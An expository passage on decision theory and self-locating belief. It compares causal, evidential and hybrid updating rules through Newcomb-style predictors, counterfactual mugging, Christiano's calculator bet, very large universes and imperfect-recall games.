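With $400,000 in the transparent box, the causal halfer takes both boxes, although taking only one is worth $100,000 more when judged in advance. As with Beauty's tickets, the causal thirder's gain is the advance gain divided by the average number of instances, 3/2.

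### Three simulations and a vote

A predictor with imperfect simulations might run several and go by the majority. Neal works out a case with three. Suppose every instance, real or simulated, takes one box with probability *p*. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The agent has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, so by taking one box she gains

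3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

This is zero when *p* is about 0.99983. Taking one box with that probability is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain is tiny, but Neal thinks it refutes the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who must always make the same choice.

The formula also allows a much worse outcome, in which a causal decision theorist leaves with $1,000. If she expects every other instance to take both boxes, her vote can't change the majority, and taking one box costs her $250 on average. She and her simulations therefore all take both. An agent who follows the hybrid rule compares policies for all four instances at once and chooses the one worth slightly more than $1,000,000.

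### The twin who decides twice

Cooper and colleagues ask whether simulations could stand in for every kind of link between an agent's choice and the world. In their terms, a "dependant" is any part of the environment whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy. If the agent does something with probability *p*, the dependant does the corresponding thing with probability *F*(*p*), where *F* is called the dependence function. For an exact copy, *F*(*p*) = *p*. For the predictor that is right 75% of the time, *F*(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*.

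Their main example is about identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against her sister. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and makes her decision at two separate wakings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora cooperates and 2 if she herself defects. The twins think alike, but Theodora is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

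*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

which rises from 1/6 to 5/6 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, at each waking, she ran three independent simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6.

Dorothea can therefore treat herself as one of seven instances, six of them in Theodora's simulations. Thirding gives her a credence of 1/7 in being herself and 6/7 in being a simulation. If she is a simulation, her choice matters when the other two simulations at that waking disagree. Cooperating then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that waking by 2/3, which helps only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking. If Dorothea is herself, cooperating costs her 2. The total gain from cooperating is

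6/7 × 3 × (4/3)*p*(1 − *p*) × *F*(*p*) − 1/7 × 2

The advance value of her policy is 3*F*(*p*)² + 2(1 − *p*), and the gain is one seventh of that value's slope. Her best plan is to cooperate with probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. If she expects to follow this plan, she gains nothing by changing her present act, so CDT permits the plan.

CDT also permits always defecting, which is worth about 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy available. Dorothea can therefore use causal reasoning to support the best plan once she expects to follow it, but she can't use it to choose that plan over the other two.

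Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, had already proved a similar result for agents without memory. There too, a bad plan can pass the causal test. Suppose the absent-minded driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for passing both. If he expects to leave at any exit he reaches, he is certain he is at the first, and he expects that if he continued, he would leave at the second and get 0. So he leaves and gets 1, although always continuing would earn him 2.

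Some dependence functions have no exact simulation model. Cooper and colleagues prove that a model exists only if the dependant's probability of each act is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities that has no negative coefficients when written in a suitable form. For example, suppose that the dependant cooperates with probability *F*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) when the agent cooperates with probability *p*. When *p* = 0, all the simulations defect and the dependant never cooperates, so it must defect whenever all the simulations defect. But when *p* = 1/2, sometimes all the simulations defect by chance. The dependant would then defect too, although *F*(1/2) = 1 means that it always cooperates.

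### Credences without simulations

In a second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. She now cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1, and she expects Theodora to cooperate at both wakings with that same probability, so Theodora must cooperate at each waking with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1). Dorothea's best policy is always to try to cooperate, which has an expected value of 2.9 in advance. No fixed number of simulations can reproduce Theodora's behaviour exactly, because this square root isn't a polynomial in *p*, but Cooper and colleagues show that larger and larger numbers of simulations can approximate any continuous dependence function.

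They also propose a theory that doesn't need simulations, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. It considers only how each dependant would respond to a slight change in the agent's policy. Each dependant has a weight ρ, and a function τ that gives the dependant's behaviour if the agent does *a* while in its position. When the agent shifts her policy by a small amount ε towards *a*, the dependant's policy changes from *F* to approximately

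*F* + ερ(τ(*a*) − *F*)

The agent's credence in being in a given position is proportional to ρ times the expected number of times that position occurs. If all the dependants are exact copies, each can have a weight of 1, and the theory reduces to ordinary thirding.

In the twins' second problem, one suitable choice gives Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's wakings a weight of 2. Dorothea's credence in being herself is then 0.8/4.8 = 1/6. If she is at one of Theodora's wakings, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2. Cooperating therefore gains

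5/6 × 3 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

and she cooperates. The paper's main theorem covers every problem of this kind in which the dependence functions are differentiable, meaning that they vary smoothly enough to have a slope everywhere. A policy passes the causal test exactly when no slight shift towards any act initially raises its advance value. Every best advance plan therefore passes.

The weights aren't unique. Another permitted set of weights gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 in being herself when she expects always to cooperate, and it also recommends cooperating. A credence that could be either 1/6 or 1/3 without affecting any decision is hard to regard as a belief about where she is. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, a practice DiGiovanni objects to.

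### Poisoned wine

The theorem doesn't cover dependence functions that jump. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent with a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if there was any chance that she would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. Her best plan is never to drink.

But an agent who expects to follow this plan is sure that the wine is good. If she is the real agent, she gains 1 by drinking now. If she is the prediction, her choice makes no difference, because she expects the real agent to leave the wine alone. So she wants to drink, however small her credence in being the real agent. The paper proves that no theory of self-locating belief avoids this result, as long as it gives some credence to being an exact copy that exists and none to situations that never occur. Under the hybrid rule,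 she compares policies. Drinking with any positive probability *p* is worth −100*p* and never drinking is worth 0, so she doesn't drink.

The theorem also requires the instances to randomise independently. Suppose a predictor simulates an agent who can pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline both. It puts $3 in whichever box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation declines. If the agent and the simulation can toss separate coins, choosing a box at random gains 50 cents on average. If they always make the same choice, taking a box loses $1 and declining is best. But a causal decision theorist who expects to decline thinks a box is worth $1.50 on average, so she pays $1 for it. An agent who follows the hybrid rule assumes the simulation would take the same box, so she declines.

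### A simulated victim

For the hybrid rule, the simulation matters most in the mugging, where the agent's evidence would otherwise exclude a world. Suppose that if Omega's coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent, tells the simulation that the coin landed tails, and asks it for $100. Omega then pays the real agent $10,000 if the simulation agrees. An agent who hears "tails" could be the real one in the tails world or the simulation in the heads world. Both worlds contain an instance with her evidence, so she rules out neither. Paying is worth $4,950, as it was before the toss, so she pays without having to care about a world she has ruled out.

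If Omega runs the simulation before the toss, there is one instance of the agent in the heads world and two in the tails world. A causal thirder then values paying at only $3,300, but under the hybrid rule paying is still worth $4,950. The change also helps an agent who sees a full transparent box. If the predictor simulates her seeing a full box, even worlds where the real box is empty contain an instance with her evidence, so she takes only the full box.

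Unlike Nesov's Omega, this one tells the simulation something false. The agent can still consider the heads world possible only if her evidence is that she heard Omega say "tails", not that the coin landed tails. If she knew that Omega never deceives anyone, including simulated people, she would rule out the heads world and refuse to pay. The simulation must also match everything she sees. If she knows that Omega's simulations never contain flies and she sees a fly on the wall, she can conclude that she is the real agent and that the coin landed tails, so she refuses to pay.

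She may not know how Omega makes its predictions. If *s* is her prior probability that it uses a simulation, and she thinks this is independent of the coin, the heads world keeps a fraction *s* of its original weight. Paying is worth

(*s* × $10,000 − $100) ÷ (1 + *s*)

so she pays if *s* is above 1/100. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that Omega runs simulations pays, while someone who puts it at 0.5% refuses. In advance, both would value a policy of paying at $4,950.

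### Whether the method of prediction should matter

It seems odd that the right choice should depend on how Omega makes its predictions. If Omega predicts as accurately from old letters as from a simulation, every policy has the same payoff in both cases, yet the hybrid rule recommends refusing only when Omega uses the letters.

Neal argues that two versions of Newcomb's problem can differ even if their predictors are equally accurate. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor uses church membership, library loans or bowling scores to predict choices in Newcomb's problem with 80% accuracy. Neal thinks the townspeople should take both boxes, because their choices and the predictions have common causes that their choices don't affect.

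Neal supports this with an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box or nobody's, depending on what most of the population would do. Someone who thinks she is typical may be 80% confident that the opaque box is full if she takes only that box. But people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. When the predictor uses a simulation, Neal recommends taking one box on causal grounds. He also doubts that any method besides simulation could be almost perfectly accurate.

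This doesn't remove the objection, because two predictors can be equally accurate without being nearly perfect. One that simulates people 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin is right 80% of the time, like the one in the town. A causal decision theorist with thirding takes one box from the simulating predictor and both from the one in the town. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the best advance plan is defined. Cooper and colleagues define it evidentially, so it depends only on how the prediction varies with the agent's policy. They note that if a predictor read the agent's genes at birth, a causal decision theorist would recommend two boxes even when planning in advance, since a commitment made later in life wouldn't change the prediction.

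An agent who follows the hybrid rule can't use Neal's causal defence, because she accepts evidential reasoning and takes one box in the town. But she has another reason to treat the two kinds of Omega differently. Hearing "tails" tells her how the coin landed if Omega uses letters, but not if it runs a simulation, so her choice depends on which method Omega uses. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't help with her loss in advance.

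Another reply is that anything that reliably acts as she does counts as an instance of her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with something based only on how it behaves or functions. She could then treat a prediction that always matches her act as an exact copy, even if the predictor runs no simulation. When they extend their theory to agents with several possible observations, an accurate prediction of her response to "tails" has a positive weight in the heads world. With weights of 1, her credence that she is that prediction is 1/2, and CDT permits paying, whatever method Omega uses.

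The reply makes the predictor's method irrelevant, but it stretches the idea of an instance. In the Norwegian and Italian town, one permitted choice of weights would give a participant a credence of 1/2 that she is a prediction somebody worked out from bowling scores. The reply would also make the hybrid rule fully updateless, as Christiano's suggestion about what it means not to exist did. If a world's payoff depends on how she would respond to her present evidence, something in that world must reflect her response. The reply counts that thing as an instance of her, so she never drops such a world.

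She could instead count something as an instance only if it goes through her reasoning with her evidence. Omega's simulation would qualify and its letters wouldn't, so the hybrid rule would still differ from full updatelessness. But some methods of prediction fall between the two, such as simulating only the last minute of her deliberation. Neal raises a related question about artificial agents, which a predictor could copy exactly. If a computer performs every operation twice to catch errors, is it running one conscious being or two? The hybrid rule doesn't require an answer, because it counts each world once however many instances it contains. But whether she pays Omega depends on whether a simulation of her last minute of deliberation counts as an instance.

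## The calculator bet and very large worlds

Omega's simulation changed the mugging because it put somebody with the victim's evidence into the heads world. In a large enough universe, the heads world can contain such a person by chance, without a simulation. Paul Christiano's calculator bet is a simple case for working out what the hybrid rule does as the number of copies grows.

### A calculator that is usually right

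An agent can bet on a mathematical statement X, for instance that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. She initially gives X a probability of 50%. Then she checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it shows "true". The bet wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. If she is now 99% confident in X, the bet has an expected value of 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, so she should refuse it.

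Christiano now supposes that the universe is so large that *N* copies of her face the same choice, each with her own calculator, and that she cares about their total winnings. The copies who see "true" all decide as she does. If X is true, there are 0.99*N* of them and they win $1 each. If X is false, there are 0.01*N* of them and they lose $10*N* between them. If she first raises her confidence to 99% and then adds up over the copies, the bet is worth

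0.99 × 0.99*N* − 0.01 × 10*N* = +0.88*N*

so she accepts. She would accept even if she stood to lose $9,800, as if she were 99.99% confident. If she puts her original 50% into the same sum, she gets

0.5 × 0.99*N* − 0.5 × 10*N* = −4.5*N*

and refuses. Dividing this by *N*/2, the average number of copies who see "true", gives −9.01 per bet, the same as for one person who trusts her calculator.

The first sum counts the calculator's answer twice, once by raising the probability of X to 99% and again by raising the stakes, because 99 times as many copies see "true" if X is true. The same double counting lowered the evidential thirder's limit for a ticket on Heads to 1/5. But thirding is controversial, whereas almost everyone would call the step from 50% to 99% ordinary learning. In the calculator case, the total number of copies is also the same whether or not X is true.

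The double counting arises only if the calculators fail independently. Suppose they share a fault, so that they are either all right or all wrong. Then all *N* copies bet whenever she does, and the bet is worth 0.99*N* − 0.01 × 1,000*N* = −9.01*N* even after she updates.

Christiano keeps EDT and gives up the update. An agent who cares about everyone whose choice matches hers has to sum over all of them, so she can't remove the second count. He thinks the usual arguments for updating, which appeal to Dutch books or to counting the observers who would have seen the same thing, show only how a person should bet. EDT should therefore take unupdated probabilities as its input, and the 99% should be an output that describes the odds she accepts. Principles such as simplicity may still shape the input. DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, sees no good reason to use such principles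 to choose starting probabilities but not to choose how to update them.

A causal decision theorist can't take Christiano's advice, because she counts only her own bet. If she left her probability for X at 50%, she would refuse to risk $2 to win $1 no matter how reliable her calculator was.

### Commenters who defend the bet

One commenter on Christiano's argument thinks the agent should accept. On this view, her decision really does affect how many copies bet, and she is right to count that as well as the evidence about X. The commenter compares the bet with a game in which every copy bets on whatever her calculator shows. At Christiano's stakes, the copies in that game lose a total of 9.01*N* whether or not X is true. In the original bet, the copies who see "false" don't bet, so if X is true, nobody loses and the total is +0.99*N*.

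The copies do make that gain if X is true. But if X is false, the copies who stay out are the ones who would have won, and the total falls to −10*N*. The average is −4.5*N*, which is better than −9.01*N* only because half as many copies bet.

A second commenter replies that the trouble comes from ignoring the copies who see "false", whose situation mirrors hers. If the bookmaker offers them the mirror-image bet and she counts their results too, the total no longer depends on X, and updating does no harm. The wide version of the hybrid rule would count their results. Counting them doesn't help her if the bookmaker approaches only the copies who see "true".

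Another objection is that EDT needs a utility for each outcome, and this agent seems to value a dollar more if she was likely to win it. But Christiano's copies live on different planets of one universe. Their total winnings are a fact about that universe, so she can value outcomes in the usual way.

Programs that learn by trial and error could make the same mistake. One comment describes many identical reinforcement-learning programs, which repeat whatever tends to bring them reward. In each round, the bookmaker approaches either those who saw "true" or those who saw "false", and every program that bets receives the group's total as its reward. When the bookmaker approaches those who saw "true", 0.99*N* programs each receive a gain of 0.99*N* if X is true, but only 0.01*N* programs each receive a loss of 10*N* if X is false. Betting therefore produces about 0.98*N*² of positive reinforcement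 and 0.1*N*² of negative reinforcement, so the programs learn to take a bet that loses money on average.

### The hybrid rule with more and more copies

With a single copy, there are four possible worlds, since X can be true or false and the calculator can show either answer. An agent who follows the hybrid rule sees "true" and drops the two worlds where it shows "false". Her credence in X rises to 0.99. With ten copies there are 2,048 worlds, one for each combination of X and the ten answers, and she can drop only the two in which all ten calculators show "false". In general, her credence in X is

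(1 − 0.01ᴺ) ÷ [(1 − 0.01ᴺ) + (1 − 0.99ᴺ)]

which falls towards 1/2 as *N* grows.

Her bets don't change in the same way. Let *L* be the amount she loses if X is false. Accepting is worth

(0.5 × 0.99*N* − 0.5 × 0.01*N* × *L*) ÷ P(some copy sees "true")

Nobody bets in the worlds she drops, so dropping them doesn't change the numerator. The denominator is positive, so it doesn't affect the sign. She therefore accepts whenever *L* is below 99, for any number of copies.

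| Copies | Credence in X | Expected bets if X is true | Expected bets if X is false | Most she will risk to win 1 | The same, with one bet for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.9 | 1.05 | 99 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 99 | 1.58 | 99 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 990 | 10 | 99 | 1.0 |

The expected numbers of bets assume that at least one copy sees "true". With 100 copies, she thinks X is only about 1.6 times as likely to be true as false, but the expected number of bets is about 63 times as high if X is true as if it is false. Multiplying the two ratios gives 99.

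The last column is for a bookmaker who makes one bet with the whole group if any copy says yes. The number of copies who agree no longer affects the payoff, so each copy's odds follow her credence, which matches the best advance plan. Among 100 copies, there is a 63% chance that at least one calculator wrongly shows "true", so a yes from somebody is weak evidence for X. If the bookmaker picked one copy at random and took only her answer, the limit would return to 99, because a randomly chosen copy is 99 times as likely to see "true" if X is true as if X is false.

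The limits in the last column also apply to an agent who cares about the average winnings of the copies who bet, and to a selfish copy who applies her credence to her own bet alone. With 1,000 copies, the selfish copy would refuse to risk $2 to win $1 on the answer of a calculator that is right 99% of the time. She can avoid this by using Armstrong's method for physically selfish agents.

### When every observation happens somewhere

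Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's argument, points out that in a large universe with enough randomness, an agent who follows the hybrid rule never rules out a world, because somebody makes every possible observation whatever the facts are. She keeps her original probabilities and chooses the act with the highest expected value. This makes her fully updateless, except that under the strict version of the rule she still chooses for one information set at a time.

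In small or predictable universes she does rule out worlds, but Finnveden notes that this changes her choice only in cases like the transparent boxes, where he thinks she should act updatelessly anyway. So he finds the update unnecessary and strange.

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, explain that any exact set of data is extremely unlikely to arise in the part of the universe we can observe. But in the large or infinite universes that cosmologists now take seriously, it is often almost certain that the same data exist somewhere and have many exact duplicates.

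In a very large world, the wide version of the hybrid rule can avoid Conitzer's Dutch book with coloured rooms. The Dutch book works because Beauty drops a world that contains a black room. If researchers on enough other planets repeat the experiment with their own coins, every world contains rooms of both colours and she drops none. She then values the waking bet at −3 per planet and refuses it. One commenter thinks this Dutch book is an even stronger argument than the calculator bet against combining EDT with any updating on observations.

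### What becomes of ordinary learning

*Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* (Meacham 2008) gives a version of the Halfer Rule whose drawback is easy to see. A person applies the rule to her "hypothetical priors", the credences she ought to have with no evidence, and then divides each world's credence among the places in it where she might be. If every world contains somebody with her evidence, the rule excludes no worlds, and a lifetime of observation leaves her credences about the world unchanged. Meacham admits that his account has counterintuitive consequences, though he thinks those of Elga's account are worse.

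Physicists had a similar argument about cosmology. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, imagine a universe that goes through many cycles, each of them red or blue. In each cycle there is a probability *p* that an observer exists. One theory holds that every cycle is red, and a rival holds that only some are. When an observer sees red, Hartle and Srednicki take the evidence to be that at least one observer exists in a red cycle. If a theory has *R* red cycles, the probability of that is

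1 − (1 − *p*)ᴿ

which has the same form as the terms in the formula for the calculator. Suppose *p* is 1/1,000, the rival theory makes one cycle in ten red, and the two theories start out equally likely. With ten cycles, seeing red raises the all-red theory to 91%. With 10,000 cycles it rises only to 61%, and with 100,000 it stays at 50%. Hartle and Srednicki accept this result. If two theories both make it certain that our data exist somewhere, they say, our data can't distinguish between them.

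In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) objects that observations "would count for nothing" in choosing between such theories, and that much of cosmology would stop being an observational science. Theories of a vast and varied universe would also gain an unfair advantage over any theory that makes our data less than certain to exist. Page wants each theory to divide a total probability of one among all the possible observations. If one region of the universe contains an observer who sees D1 and 999 others each contain an observer who sees D2, both observations certainly occur, but the probability of observing D1 is 0.001.

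Hartle and Srednicki call this kind of reasoning the "selection fallacy", because it treats us as if some process had picked us at random from all observers. They think it would be absurd to reject a theory because it makes humans unusual, for example by predicting that far more intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere than on Earth. Page agrees that no such process took place but thinks we may calculate as if it had. He compares this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where all the branches exist but an observer may still assign probabilities to what she will see.

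Thirding avoids both problems. It counts only observers who have our evidence, so beings on Jupiter make no difference. In the red and blue universe, it favours the all-red theory by ten to one no matter how many cycles there are. Its drawback is that it also favours any theory that predicts more copies of us.

The dispute matters less for betting. Ten times as many observers see red if every cycle is red. If all of them can bet on the all-red theory and an agent cares about their total winnings, the hybrid rule has her accept odds of up to ten to one, whatever her credence. For such bets, she acts as if she had learned from what she saw. Page's complaint still applies when she simply wants to know which theory is true, or when a single decision applies to everyone.

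She also can't use the rule to predict what she will see next. If her duplicates have different futures, she needs what Srednicki and Hartle call a xerographic distribution, which assigns a probability to being each of them. *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010) stresses that a theory of the universe doesn't determine this distribution. She doesn't need it to plan, only to make predictions such as how likely she is to see rain tomorrow.

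The Halfer Rule gives more credence to theories with larger universes, as long as those universes are not yet large enough to contain every observation. Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* describes a theorist who adds a trillion similar universes to a theory, differing only in how random processes turned out. If an agent's exact evidence is very unlikely to arise in any one of them, the addition makes it up to a trillion times as likely that somebody has that evidence. Her credence in the enlarged theory rises accordingly, although she has observed nothing of the other universes.

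### Whether the size of the universe should matter

Suppose the passenger on the night train has exact duplicates on *N* planets, and all their trains follow the same timetable. After a non-stop night, the railways pay each passenger 8 if they predict that she would have accepted the bet on waking. On such a night, each passenger has a one-in-a-million chance of dreaming about a dark platform and a traveller with a bet, and she couldn't tell this dream from the real thing.

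With one planet, a passenger who follows the hybrid rule sees a platform and drops almost all of the non-stop worlds, so she refuses the bet. With more planets, it becomes likelier that somebody is dreaming on a non-stop night. Let *h* be the probability that at least one passenger is. Before rescaling, accepting is worth

1/2 × *h* × 8 − 1/2

per planet, which is positive when *h* is above 1/8. This takes about 134,000 planets. She therefore refuses in a universe with 100,000 of these trains and accepts in one with 200,000.

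The possibility that she is the dreamer herself is a weak defense of the switch, because only about one in two million experiences like hers is a dream, however many planets there are. The hybrid rule makes her answer depend on whether a stranger on a distant planet is dreaming an experience like hers, whereas a fully updateless passenger accepts the bet in a universe of any size and a causal thirder always refuses it.

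The size of the universe is easier to accept as a reason if each planet has its own timetable, because about half the trains then actually run without stopping and their passengers receive the 8. Likewise, if Omega tossed a separate coin on each planet, the victim of a counterfactual mugging could be paying to benefit copies who actually exist.

Finnveden suggests asking an agent whether she would help a copy of herself who has just had one different experience, and whether she would help a version of herself that seems not to exist. He thinks it is clearly reasonable to answer yes to both, and that it may be sensible for a selfish agent to answer no to both. An agent who follows the hybrid rule and has impartial values would answer yes to the first and no to the second. He suspects this combination depends on a confusion about existence. In a very large universe, the conflict disappears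 in practice because almost every version of her exists.

### Making copies after a win

An agent who updates on how many copies of her exist can be tempted to create more. In a case from the comments, she cares only about how much money a charity receives. She can donate $10, or spend it on a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of winning $100. She can also cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind. Under the "buy and copy" plan, she buys the ticket and, if it wins, donates the prize and creates 1,000 copies whose memories end at the present moment, while she is still considering the plan. If the ticket loses, she creates no copies.

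If she adopts the plan, there are 1,001 instances with her present evidence in a winning world and one in a losing world. A thirder's credence that the ticket wins is therefore

(0.01 × 1,001) ÷ (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91

An evidential thirder expects the charity to get $91 if she adopts the plan and $10 if she doesn't, so she buys the ticket, even though its expected donation before the draw is only $1. The copies give her evidence that she is in a world where she has won, but they don't increase the donation. Any number of copies above ten makes the plan look better than donating the $10.

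Under the hybrid rule, she counts each world once. Both worlds contain somebody with her evidence, so she values the plan at $1 and donates the $10. A causal thirder also refuses the ticket, because buying it makes a difference only if she is the original, and the original's chance of winning is still 1%.

The commenter considers this a fairly decisive argument against combining EDT with thirding. DiGiovanni grants that arranging to receive this kind of good news is counterintuitive, but he thinks evidential decision theorists already have good reasons to accept similar results.

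### Proofs as evidence

The calculator gives unreliable evidence about mathematics, but another comment is about an agent who proves something. Let Y1 and Y2 be two unrelated mathematical statements, each with a 50% probability of being true, and let X now be the claim that both are true. One copy tries to prove Y1 and another tries to prove Y2. Each succeeds if her statement is true, and neither has time to try the other statement.

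A copy who proves Y1 raises her credence in X from 1/4 to 1/2. She then considers a bet that wins 1 if X is true and loses 2 if it is false. If X is true, the other copy has also found a proof, and both bet and win. If X is false, she bets alone. Provided that she expects the other copy to decide as she does, the bet is worth

1/2 × 2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1 × 2 = 0

so she will accept any slightly better terms. But in advance, the policy is worth 1/4 × 2 − 1/2 × 2 = −1/2. It would break even only at equal stakes.

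A bookmaker can exploit her with one bet before she looks for a proof and another after she finds it:

| | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements are true | −1 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Only her statement is true | +1.1 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Her statement is false | 0 | No offer | 0 |

She accepts the first bet because the first two rows are equally likely. After finding a proof, she values the second bet at 1/2 × 2 × 0.7 − 1/2 × 1.2 = 0.1 and accepts it too. She can't come out ahead, and she loses whenever she finds a proof.

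A reply in the same discussion identifies this as Conitzer's Dutch book in another form, with a proof of Y1 in place of a white room and a proof of Y2 in place of a black one. The strict version of the hybrid rule again avoids the Dutch book. Under it, she counts only copies who have proved Y1, so the second bet is worth 1/2 × 0.7 − 1/2 × 1.2 = −0.25, and she refuses it.

The commenter who proposed the case thinks the argument against updating on proofs is weaker than the one against updating on observations. The argument about proofs works only if the agent links her choice to that of somebody who proved a different statement, and "buy and copy" seems to have no equivalent for proofs. According to the reply, the agent's losses depend on whose choices she counts as linked to her own, not on the kind of evidence. The calculation would be the same if Y1 and Y2 were claims about the expansion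 rate of the universe and the density of its matter, which two copies tested by experiment.

Another commenter asks whether someone who stops updating must also freeze her credences when she learns new mathematics or thinks of a new hypothesis. The hybrid rule doesn't settle this. It lets an agent drop a world in which nobody has her evidence, but she first needs a list of possible worlds, and a proof may show that some worlds on her list were never possible.

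## What the failures share and whether an agent would keep the rule

The formula that explained the mugging, applied to whole plans, shows why the hybrid rule matches the best advance plan in some cases and falls short of it in others. Let *a* be the agent's act after observation *O*, and let *b* stand for her acts after all other observations. Her whole plan has the advance value

V(*a*, *b*) = P × In(*a*, *b*) + (1 − P) × Out(*a*, *b*)

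As before, P is the probability that some instance observes *O*, and In and Out are the expected payoffs in the worlds she keeps and the worlds she drops. The hybrid rule compares acts by In alone. Suppose she compares *a* with another act *a*′ while keeping *b* the same, and neither act changes the probability or the payoff of any dropped world. The second term then cancels:

V(*a*, *b*) − V(*a*′, *b*) = P × (In(*a*, *b*) − In(*a*′, *b*))

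Since P is positive, the hybrid rule ranks the two acts in the same order as their advance values. But this only gives her the best act to go with *b*. Apart from ties, the rule is certain to match the best advance plan if:

- her act after *O* changes neither the probability nor the payoff of a dropped world,
- she holds her acts after other observations fixed while she compares, and
- those other acts are already the ones in the best plan.

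The rule can also match the plan by luck. If Omega offered only $50 after heads, she would still ignore the heads world, but refusing to pay $100 would be the best policy anyway.

| What fails | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Absent-minded driver, Beauty's tickets, one bet per calculator, mugging with a simulated victim | She follows the best advance plan |
| Her act changes what a dropped world pays | Counterfactual mugging, the railway's reward, the Low card | She gives up large gains to avoid small costs |
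| Her act changes how likely a world is to be dropped | Transparent boxes | She takes both boxes but rarely sees a full one |
| She lets other acts vary with this one | Coloured rooms, named deciders and proofs, under the wide version | She counts linked acts only in the worlds she keeps |
| The other acts are fixed but wrong | Single ticket on matching coins, coordination between rooms, named deciders, under the strict version | She can get stuck with a poor plan |

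If she hasn't dropped any worlds, In is the value of the whole plan, so letting other acts vary does no harm. This is the case in the coordination game with a white room and a black one.

### Making a new plan after learning something

An agent who has just learned a fact might want to reconsider her later acts instead of holding them fixed. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, discuss a game from Piccione and Rubinstein in which this causes trouble. A coin toss puts the agent in one of two situations, left or right. She sees which one she is in, and can stop for a payoff of 2 or continue. If she continues, she forgets what she saw and then chooses L or R. In the left situation, L pays 3 and R pays −6. In the right situation, L pays −2 and R pays 4.

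The best advance plan is to stop on the left, continue on the right and press R. It is worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 4 = 3. But once she sees that she is on the left, she drops the other world and would like to continue and press L, for 3 instead of 2. On the right, she would like to continue and press R. She can't carry out both intentions, because when she reaches the buttons she won't know which one she formed. If she continues in both situations, the best she can do is press L, which gives her an average of

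1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2 = 0.5

Under the strict version of the hybrid rule, she takes it as given that she will press R. Continuing on the left would then leave her 6 worse off, so she stops, as planned.

But the strict version also lets her keep worse plans. If she expects to press L, she continues on the left and stops on the right, for an average of 2.5. If she expects to press each button half the time, she stops in both situations and gets 2. She can't gain in either case by changing what she does at a single information set.

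### What each theory accepts as an equilibrium

In the games that Tewolde and colleagues study, an act matters only if the agent takes it, so the agent's act after *O* can't affect a dropped world. A plan is therefore an equilibrium under the strict hybrid rule exactly when no change at a single information set would raise the plan's advance value. It is as if each information set had its own player and all the players shared one payoff.

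Under CDT with generalized thirding, a plan is an equilibrium exactly when it is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point. At such a point, no slight permitted shift in the probabilities raises the advance value to first order, so any gain shrinks faster than the shift itself. This follows because, as with the absent-minded driver, the slope of the advance value in the direction of an act equals the value a causal thirder gives that act multiplied by her expected number of visits to the information set.

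Every best advance plan passes both tests, and every plan that passes the hybrid test passes the causal one. Tewolde and colleagues credit this ordering to a 2022 working paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. The reverse doesn't hold. In the game with an expected payoff of 5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y), an agent who plays C and X gets nothing. Changing C to L or R on a single visit still gets her nothing, since the payoff of 5 requires L on one visit and R on the other. C therefore passes the causal test, but it fails the hybrid test because mixing L and R equally at both visits would yield 5/4. Playing R and Y passes both tests but yields only 1, so it isn't the best plan.

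The two tests are the same if the agent never visits an information set twice in one course of play. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example in which both accept a poor strategy. An agent presses Left or Right, forgets which she pressed, and presses again. She gets 2 for pressing Right twice, 1 for pressing Left twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If she expects to press Left at the other point, she should press Left now, so pressing Left twice is an equilibrium, and it would still be one if she got a million for pressing Right twice.

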